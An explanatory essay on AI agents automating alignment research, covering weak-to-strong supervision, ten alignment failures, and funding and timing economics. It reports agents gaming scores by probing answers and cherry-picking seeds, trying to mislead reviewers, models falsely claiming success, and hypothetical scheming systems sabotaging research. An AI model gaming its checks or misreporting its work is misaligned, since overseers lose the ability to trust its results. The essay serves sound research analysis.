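Some alignment questions have an automatic check. If a laboratory can score how often a model lies, an AI agent can try a training method, read the score and try again. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two studies of agents that work this way, which they call automated alignment researchers (AARs).

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

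In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* on a problem that resembles one of the hardest in alignment, training AI systems more capable than the people who train them. A small model stands in for the human teacher, and a larger, more capable model is the student. The student learns only from the teacher's answers, many of which are wrong. The automated alignment researchers (AARs) look for a training method that still brings out the student's full ability. Leike, who in 2022 had proposed automating alignment research, was one of the five authors.

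The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score after training on correct answers − teacher's score).

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the student would get 80% right if it learned from correct answers. If the student reaches 70% by learning from the teacher, it has recovered half the gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 would mean the student did as well with the teacher's answers as it would have with correct ones.

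In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AARs running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. In the example above, a PGR of 0.23 would mean a score of 64.6%, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

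The comparison with people is rough. If the two authors worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours on the task, a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on the test questions. The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high for that reason, though luck alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23.

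A better test is whether the methods work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to judging answers in mathematics and programming, changing only their settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relies on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse there.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method at production scale, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment and was not the best one they had. It corrects the teacher's labels using the larger model's own preferences, and in the production data those preferences were too weak to correct much. They suspect that they elicited the preferences in the wrong way, since they tried only one. Nobody has yet shown that such methods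 work on large models, though a single failed transfer doesn't rule it out.

### Directions and shortcuts

When the nine agents received no directions, they soon concentrated on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Another team of nine, in which each agent started from a different broad direction, improved much faster and finished with a higher PGR. In the production function, assigning directions probably raised λ, because the agents duplicated less of one another's work. But there was only one team of each kind, so part of the difference may be chance.

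More detailed instructions made the agents' results worse. In earlier trials, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas for the agents to carry out, but most of them again came from a few approaches, and many that sounded good failed in practice. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, because they rushed into full experiments without first running a quick check on the main assumption.

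The AARs also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so they could ignore the teacher. On programming, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some agents trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the result that scored highest by chance. Others worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

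Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work. The researchers used the chatbot task for the main search partly because it was harder to cheat on. A hundred times as many agents would search a hundred times as hard for shortcuts as well as good methods, so a scoring system that withstands nine agents may not withstand 900.

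### Ten alignment failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. For each behavior, five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted the score to a forum that the other four could read.

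Each benchmark score is the model's improvement from training as a share of the improvement needed for a perfect result. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the three to five benchmark scores for each failure. Scores of 90% and 40% on two benchmarks would combine to 60%, but a zero on any benchmark makes the combined score zero. They also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

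| Alignment failure | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best | Hours to pass the best human idea |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 44 | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks (answering disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 6.7 |
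| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination (claims that a source doesn't support) | 200 | 40% | |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) | 221 | 26% | 7.4 |

For every failure, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the AARs had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all cases they improved behavior in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. Methods that the AARs developed against only one benchmark did not generalize this way, so the results depend on people first building several good benchmarks.

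The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The AARs beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9). On three of the seven, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities. On the other four, the AARs took 8.6 hours on average.

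These figures can be used to roughly convert copies to labor. The researchers together had up to 32 hours per failure, and five agents working for 6.4 hours also come to 32 hours. An agent-hour would then be worth about one human hour, at $4 in model use instead of $150 in wages. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could learn from dozens of experiments, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. People who could also run experiments would probably have done better, which would make each agent-hour worth less.

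They also warn that the AARs' result is biased upward because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. An error of that size would matter little for jailbreaks, where the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the best AAR method closed 67%. On sycophancy, where the figures are 12% and 26%, it would account for more than half of the difference.

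Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure.

### Smaller tests in the August study

To see what made the team effective, Chen and colleagues removed one part of the setup at a time and repeated the work on sycophancy. The share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1% without the shared forum, and from 29.4% to 20.7% without the initial survey of published research. Each condition was a single run, so they call the results only suggestive. If the complete setup's two scores, 23.3% and 29.4%, came from separate runs, chance can change the result by about as much as removing the forum did.

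The AARs again converged on a few approaches. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. Scores kept rising while variety stayed flat or fell slightly, so the lack of variety did no obvious harm here. Starting from a human idea didn't help. Perhaps published research already contained a good approach to these failures and the remaining work was mostly refinement, whereas weak-to-strong supervision still needed a wider search.

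Another trial was closer to how companies might use AARs. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8.

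That is an impressive result for so little data, but the comparison favors Sonnet, which tried to improve its score on the same automated audit that measured the result. The audit covered only the ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has to prevent others too. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether gains like these survive when a company later trains the model for other tasks.

Cheating was less common than the April study might suggest. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer (some cases fit more than one group). None of the 39 became the reported method for any failure. However, the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the model that confirmed cheating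 were all Claude Opus 4.8. A trick that this model doesn't recognize as cheating could have passed every check, so 2.4% is a minimum.

### Reading the progress curves

Both studies plot the best score so far against the work done, but these curves may be a poor guide to the returns from a surge in labor. Progress on sycophancy looks like diminishing returns. The AARs passed 12% after 7.4 hours and finished at 26%. If the run lasted the full 48 hours, the pace fell from about 1.6 points an hour to about 0.3. On jailbreaks, progress sped up. The team needed 14.5 hours to pass 10%, then reached 67% in at most another 34 hours. That looks more like a threshold, with most of the gain coming after the agents found an approach that worked.

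A flattening curve is hard to interpret, because the best score so far would flatten even if the agents learned nothing. By Kortum's formula, 150 random methods would set a new record between five and six times on average, with about half of those records in the first ten methods. Chen and colleagues also ended a run early if its score stopped improving, so a curve can end in a plateau partly because they stopped the run there.

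Comparing failures is even less informative. The AARs tried the most methods on sycophancy, where they made the least progress, and the fewest on reward hacking, where they made the most. This was because reward hacking was easier and left them little to improve, not because more attempts caused worse results.

The main problem is that neither study varied the number of agents. Wen and colleagues plot PGR against the total hours worked by all nine agents. At 800 hours, the curve would predict the same PGR whether nine agents worked 89 hours each or 800 agents worked one hour each. But a single training run takes up to two hours, so many of the 800 agents might not finish even one experiment. The claim that thousands of AARs could "compress months of human research into hours" therefore goes well beyond the data.

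The August study has the same limitation. On deception, five agents tried 163 methods, so each tried about 33 in a row and could learn from the earlier ones. If 163 agents tried one method each, the whole search would take an hour or two, but no agent could build on another's result. The forum test doesn't address this limitation, because it changed how the agents shared information but kept their number at five.

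A direct test, like the one on pandoc, would have teams of 5, 50 and 500 agents work on the same failure. At $4 an hour per agent, the team of 500 would cost about $96,000 in model use over 48 hours, plus the cost of chips for training. Anthropic could afford that, and the test would give the first estimate of λ for any kind of alignment research.

The estimate would still apply only to fast experiments. Chen and colleagues expect alignment progress to slow once the important failures appear only during tasks that take days. If each trial took three days, 33 consecutive trials would take more than three months, compared with less than two days here.

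### Problems without a score

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good measures for agents to improve. For some of the most important questions, nobody has such a measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated research on these questions could convince a laboratory that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and their argument has six steps:

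1. An automated alignment program has to end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own). The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Making this estimate takes judgments that have no clear standard of success, and on which people are systematically unreliable.
3. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, whether people or AI systems do it.
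4. Such errors are likely to be harder to find in AI research than in human research.
5. Alignment can't count on experience to correct them, because a company may deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.
6. Developers therefore have to train agents to make these judgments well the first time, and no known method reliably does so.

The second step includes judging what laboratory tests imply about behavior in situations too dangerous to test. A company can't give a powerful system a real chance to do serious harm, so it has to infer how the system would behave from honesty tests, studies of weaker models and measurements of the system's internal computations. The step also includes judging how to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light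 waves, despite a lack of evidence. Experiments eventually corrected them, and the decades this took did no great harm.

AI errors may be harder to find than human errors, for several reasons. Training rewards research that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers overlook. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. There will also be much more research to review, and some of it may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

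These reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured how many errors survive review in AI research compared with human research. The evidence that Bowkis and colleagues cite concerns errors that people did catch. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases. These results show that current models misreport their work when a task is too hard, but they don't show that reviewers would miss it.

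The fifth step seems most convincing for a system that could cause a catastrophe as soon as it is deployed. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, some errors should show up earlier and do less damage. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models write out their intentions. But a scheming system would have a reason to behave well until the stakes were high, so a good record with earlier generations might be weak evidence that it is safe.

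### Judging the work and judging the worker

Carlsmith, who shares the worry about questions that people can judge only by thinking about them, distinguishes between evaluating research by its content and by how it was produced. For example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check its claims, or can look at who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. Most evaluation combines the two.

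This distinction answers the objection to Bowkis and colleagues that people who could recognize a solution to alignment found by human researchers should be able to recognize the same solution from an AI system. People usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to do honest work, but they may not have that assurance about an AI system. Without it, they would need to check the work itself more thoroughly before trusting it.

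AI systems could help with the checking by breaking a hard question into parts that people can judge, or by debating each other while a person decides who is right. Carlsmith thinks such methods, known as *scalable oversight*, probably have limits. A large team of ordinary online workers would probably struggle to judge new research in string theory, however well someone divided the task. But the aim at first is only to evaluate research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier than evaluating a superintelligence's work.

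Bowkis and colleagues reply that some of the parts will still be difficult judgments on which experts disagree. Combining the parts is also a problem, and they say existing methods don't handle it satisfactorily. Each part of a safety assessment is a probability, and the parts may all be wrong for the same reason, whereas in a debate about a proof, the conclusion follows if every step is correct.

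Evaluating an automated researcher means finding out how it behaves on problems that people can't check. A laboratory could train an agent on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that people can still grade, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't grade. But an agent could learn either to do good research or to produce research that looks good to reviewers, and it would get the same marks either way on problems that reviewers grade correctly. Tools that reveal a model's goals could distinguish the two cases if they become reliable enough.

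Carlsmith also sees two grounds for optimism. Companies need to evaluate AI work in biology, business and AI development too, so they have a strong commercial reason to solve the problem. And agents that are good at experimental research could run a huge number of studies on evaluation. One such topic is weak-to-strong supervision, which the April study examined. A weak-to-strong method that worked generally would help people supervise research they can't score, although the only production trial so far found no clear gain.

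However, he doesn't rely on commercial incentives, because companies may automate AI development first and get to the harder kinds of evaluation too late. Failures are also less serious outside safety work, where a company can try again if a flawed evaluation ruins a training run. That may not be possible after a flawed safety assessment.

### Errors that every copy shares

A laboratory with a hundred times as many agents could ask many of them the same question and average their answers. This removes errors that differ from copy to copy, but not errors that all copies share. Suppose each copy estimates how often a new model would misbehave. Its estimate contains a random error of its own, typically 10 percentage points, and an error of 3 points that comes from its training and is the same in every copy. The average of N estimates is then typically wrong by

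√(3² + 10²/N)

percentage points.

| Copies | Typical error if copies share no error | Typical error with the shared error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 points | 10.4 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 3.0 points |

The first hundredfold increase in copies cuts the error by more than two thirds, but the second barely changes it. The laboratory may not notice, because the copies' answers differ only in their random errors, not in the error they share. If it judged by how closely 10,000 copies agree, it would expect their average to be within about 0.1 points of the truth, but the typical error is 3.0 points. Adding a second type of model, whose shared error is just as large but unrelated, would reduce that to 2.1 points, which no number of extra copies of the first model could do.

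Shared errors matter most when a laboratory combines evidence to reach a conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each suggesting that the next system isn't scheming. All ten may assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose the probability of scheming is 50% before the research begins. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the system isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the probability of scheming to 0.1%.

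Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all the papers would be reassuring whether or not the system was scheming. After ten papers, the probability of scheming is 9.2%, more than 90 times as high as it would be without that doubt. After 1,000 papers it is still 9.1%. A single study that reduced the doubt about the theory from 10% to 1% would lower the probability to about 1.1%.

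A hundred times as many papers of the same kind would therefore add almost nothing to the case for safety, even if every paper was competent. They could make matters worse if their number made the laboratory more confident. Extra labor would be best used to look for and test assumptions that the existing papers share, but agents that share an assumption may be poor at noticing it. Human reviewers can help, though Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers also share biases.

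One proposal is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check carefully. Another is to test reviewers on questions only experts can answer, which would show how many errors get past a reviewer who knows less than the author.

### Research questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research without a score. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model use and separate funds for chips to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers, after months of work on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

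The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the original authors'. They tested them on small datasets they had made or selected themselves, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course.

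The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, beat the human ideas in the August study. The tools and time limits were different, but the contrast suggests that having a score greatly affects what the model can achieve. On a scored problem, an agent finds out within an hour or two that an idea has failed, whereas the agents here had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both possible biases but consider the papers clearly poor. Two failures are also a very small sample. Even an agent that succeeded 78% of the time would fail twice in a row in about 5% of cases. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software showed nearly all the same weaknesses, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger. More recent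 models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

Experts and AI reviewers easily saw the errors in these papers, unlike the hidden errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. The AI reviewers raised many of the same problems as the experts while the work was still under way, and across dozens of rounds the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents usually responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the experiments.

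A bigger budget would not have helped much, since both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Two different models failed in nearly the same ways, so if a laboratory instead ran a hundred copies of one model separately on each question and kept any attempt that its AI reviewers accepted, the copies might well repeat the same mistakes.

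## What the surge does to the value of work done before it

Until agents can handle questions like these, people will have to work on them. But if a surge then supplies far more labor than people ever did, their work today may hardly affect the final result. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum essay, treats this view with suspicion but concedes that it "has a certain logic".

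### How much a surge dilutes earlier work

Under logarithmic returns, the progress from an extra researcher-year is inversely proportional to the stock of researcher-years already accumulated. In a field of 1,000 researchers that has grown by 25% a year, one year of hundredfold labor (m = 100) raises the stock from 4,000 researcher-years to 104,000, or 26 times as much. An extra researcher-year from before the surge therefore contributes 1/26 of what it would have contributed without the surge.

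An extra 1,000 researcher-years of work today would advance the field by about 0.9 years of ordinary progress. After the surge, the same work would leave the field only two weeks of ordinary progress ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The agents could do 1,000 researcher-years of work in less than four days.

Under a square-root law, an early researcher-year keeps about 1/5 of its value if people care about the absolute amount of progress, because the square root of 26 is 5.1. If they care about percentage improvements, early work is diluted 26-fold here too.

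A shorter or weaker surge dilutes early work much less.

| Surge | Growth in stock | Value kept, logarithmic | Value kept, square root |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| m = 100 for a year | 26-fold | 4% | 20% |
| m = 10 for a year | 3.5-fold | 29% | 53% |
| m = 100 for a month | 3.1-fold | 32% | 57% |

The surge could well be short. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* argues that by the time AI systems speed up alignment research more than threefold, superintelligence will be only years or months away, unless developers agree to slow down.

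Early work on a single problem of unknown difficulty changes the outcome only if the problem requires slightly more effort than the field would otherwise put in. If the difficulty D could lie anywhere in the four orders of magnitude above 4,000 researcher-years, the extra 1,000 researcher-years raise the chance of success by 2.4 percentage points without a surge, but by only 0.1 points with one.

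A surge can also make early work more valuable. If D is equally likely to be anywhere between 100,000 and 110,000 researcher-years, the extra 1,000 achieve nothing without a surge. With one, they take the stock from 104,000 to 105,000 and raise the chance of solving alignment by 10 percentage points. But nobody knows the difficulty of alignment that precisely.

### When early and late labor are not interchangeable

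These calculations assume that a researcher-year adds the same amount to the stock whenever it happens. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) examines when that is wrong. One reader suggested that people who start early do a larger share of the total work. Another replied that if early researchers take the easy discoveries, they leave harder ones for everyone else, so the two effects should cancel out. The reply is right if agents would have made the same discoveries in the first days of a surge.

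Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. People who work on a distant risk may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do something others would have done anyway. He thought specific research could therefore be worth less than a tenth as much now as later. But he thought work that improved the field's direction or brought in more labor could be worth ten times as much now as later. For example, an hour spent recruiting early might produce a hundred hours of work later.

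Ord was writing when surveyed experts put human-level AI around 2040, so he expected to have decades. If a surge is only a few years away, nearsightedness is less of a problem, but recruiting people has less time to produce results. The closest equivalent today is work that makes the coming AI labor more productive. If ten people spend a year building better tools that make the agents 1% more productive, the tools add 1,000 researcher-years over a year at m = 100, compared with ten if the same people had done research directly. Even if the agents would have made the same improvement themselves after a month, the early work would add about 83 researcher-years.

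Some early work may also be necessary for the surge to happen. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good research to train AI systems on and few experts to give them feedback. Doing more human research today adds to both. He also warns that scheming systems might sabotage their research or withhold their best work, so developers need ways to prevent this before they rely on AI labor.

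The surge could also arrive too late. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) favors earlier work, other things being equal, because nobody knows when a risk will arrive and more people will probably work on it later. Early work still helps if the risk comes too soon for later work to be done. Suppose there is a 10% chance that dangerous systems arrive before the surge. Under logarithmic returns, an early researcher-year then keeps 13% of its value on average instead of 4%, and about three quarters of that 13% comes from the case in which the surge is too late.

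Serial depth is another reason to start early, since agents that arrive a year before a deadline can't complete a three-year study. Ord was least certain of this reason, because the business examples he knew involved lead times of a couple of years at most. But even a lead time that short matters when the surge may be only a couple of years away.

### Formulating the problems

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. An example is defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. In March, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. Africa expected AI to roughly double people's productivity at formulating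 questions, with no sudden jump before about September 2027.

If Africa is right, a surge hardly dilutes early work on formulation. In the field of 1,000 researchers, a year at twice the usual labor would raise the stock from 4,000 researcher-years to only 6,000, so an early researcher-year would keep two thirds of its value.

The evidence for this is mostly informal. Africa relies on conversations with people at AI companies and on the experience of colleagues, who said they had not yet found the right questions for three of their five research programs. Africa calls the quantitative evidence "thin". Africa noted that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, had risen from about 10% to 37.5% within a few months. But people formulated those problems, so the rise is weak evidence about whether AI can formulate its own.

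Smaller trials in the August study show how much depends on good measures. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap. On two benchmarks the team hadn't seen, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. They then gave three teams of eight agents one jailbreak benchmark each. The teams trained and scored 453 methods, but the winning methods barely improved results on average on benchmarks they hadn't been scored on.

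The agents could also have scored well by making models refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had included a check that disqualified methods that did this too often. On one jailbreak benchmark, the disqualified methods closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the acceptable ones. Without the check, more agents would only have produced more models that refuse too much.

More work on the same benchmarks may also add little safety. For prompt injection, Chen and colleagues ran a separate behavioral audit of methods from different parts of the ranking. A mid-ranked method produced a 6.2-point improvement, compared with 6.6 points for the top-ranked one. Perhaps methods developed on these benchmarks can't improve safety more generally, or perhaps such small models can't get much safer. If the benchmarks are the limit, a year spent improving them before the surge could be worth far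 more than another year of work on training methods.

Early work can also make the agents' later results more trustworthy, for example by testing a theory that thousands of their papers will rely on. But people may not be good at directing the agents' research. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to set the targets at first and later to act more like a funding body, judging results and allocating resources. They also say that human judgment is systematically flawed at steering a body of research.

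### Two tests of human direction

Anthropic's two studies appear to conflict on whether agents benefit from human direction. Assigned directions helped in the April study, but researchers' own ideas did not help in the August one.

The April directions helped agents avoid duplicating one another's work, but they were deliberately vague, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). One agent's directions suggested tools for studying a model's internal computations, and another's suggested reweighting the training data. Even the team without directions recovered almost three times as much of the performance gap as the human researchers had.

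In the main August test, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's detailed idea with 30 that did not. In the guided runs, every agent in a team got the same idea, so it could not help them divide the work. They had to implement it faithfully first but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. Both groups also had a survey of published research, so the unguided agents had plenty of human ideas to draw on. The test therefore shows only that agents didn't need a person to choose their starting point.

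A follow-up on jailbreaks was closer to the April design. Chen and colleagues ran seven teams without a human idea, seven that shared a human idea, and seven in which each of the five agents started from a different human idea. Teams with different ideas tried more varied methods at first, equivalent to about 3.7 equally common types, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared an idea. But this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and every kind of team later settled on little more than one type. The teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead, though the differences were within the margin of error.

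Weak-to-strong supervision may have needed a wider search than jailbreaks did. Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind, so the August comparisons are statistically stronger, but those comparisons cover only well-studied failures.

More variety isn't always better, either. In another August trial, a judge model rejected any proposal it rated as not surprising enough. Benchmark scores stayed the same or improved, but in the behavioral audit the winning method was much safer on power seeking and less safe on sycophancy.

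Neither study tested Africa's claim, because people had chosen the problems and built the measures for every team. But the August results suggest that agents can easily replace a year of early work inventing training methods for well-measured failures. To test whether agents can also replace the people who formulate problems, a laboratory could have some teams of agents design their own benchmarks and give other teams benchmarks designed by people. It could then compare the resulting models on failures that neither group had measured.

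### Research now, preparation or savings

A funder can pay for human research now or save the money to buy AI labor later. If the two kinds of labor are interchangeable and the surge is certain, the form of returns doesn't affect the choice, because both add to the same final stock of research. The funder should buy whichever is cheaper. At the August study's rates of $150 an hour for people and $4 for agents, the saved money buys about 37 times as much research if an agent-hour produces as much as a human hour.

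The form of returns matters when the surge may come too late. If it did, money saved for it would be wasted, while research done now would add to a small stock and be worth a lot. The table shows how likely a late surge must be for research now to be the better choice, assuming a timely surge would raise the stock 26-fold.

| Research a saved dollar buys later | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
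|---|---:|---:|
| 37 times as much | 58% | 88% |
| 5 times as much | 13% | 44% |
| The same amount | Any chance | Any chance |

Research now is a better hedge under logarithmic returns, because extra labor adds little once a surge is under way. Saving is more attractive under square-root returns, because late labor keeps more of its value. The top row may be realistic for training methods that agents can test against a score. Agents may be worth much less on conceptual questions, so the funder should pay people to work on those now.

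With threshold returns, the funder needs to judge where D lies. If D may be only slightly above the present stock of research, work done now could solve the problem before a surge. If D is far beyond what people can reach, saving is better, unless the extra human work would also be enough to bring the total past D at the end of the surge. If the surge will easily pass D, extra research before or during it only brings the solution forward by a few days.

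Preparation can be valuable under all three forms because it increases the labor that the whole surge supplies. Under logarithmic returns, making agents 1% more productive adds about the same amount of progress whether the surge is a hundredfold or a thousandfold, while a year of direct research before the surge loses value as the surge grows. Under square-root returns, preparation becomes more valuable as the surge grows. With a threshold, preparation helps if the surge would otherwise fall just short of it.

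Savings may be of little use without preparation. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, urges funders to reward work that makes it possible to spend over $100 million on automated safety labor. At $4 an hour, $100 million buys 25 million agent-hours, or about 12,500 years of full-time work. An organization could use that much labor well only if it had enough good problems for the agents and ways to check their results.

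Some preparation also has to happen inside AI companies. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* notes that methods requiring large training runs need the company's support at a time when computing power is especially scarce. The post also expects AI to take over much of the technical work on evaluations and monitoring before it can help much with threat modeling (working out how an AI system could cause harm). A funder can therefore pay to automate that technical work now while people continue with threat modeling.

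Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a philanthropist who can spend on safety research, spend on influence over AI development, or save. For a problem of medium difficulty and a median forecast of 2030 for human-level AI, the best schedule did 39% better than spending a constant 2% each on research and influence. For a hard problem and a median of 2050, the gain was under 2%. The report concludes that funders should probably spend more now, but its model keeps diminishing returns constant over time and represents other people's research poorly, and a surge would change both.

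*Africa* recommends that funders stop paying for extra capacity to run experiments and instead support people with good judgment about research directions and the tools to make use of that judgment. The paper expresses little confidence in the advice to hire many such people. If AI learns to formulate problems sooner than the paper predicts, the people hired would lose much of their advantage, but agents could still use the benchmarks those people had already built.
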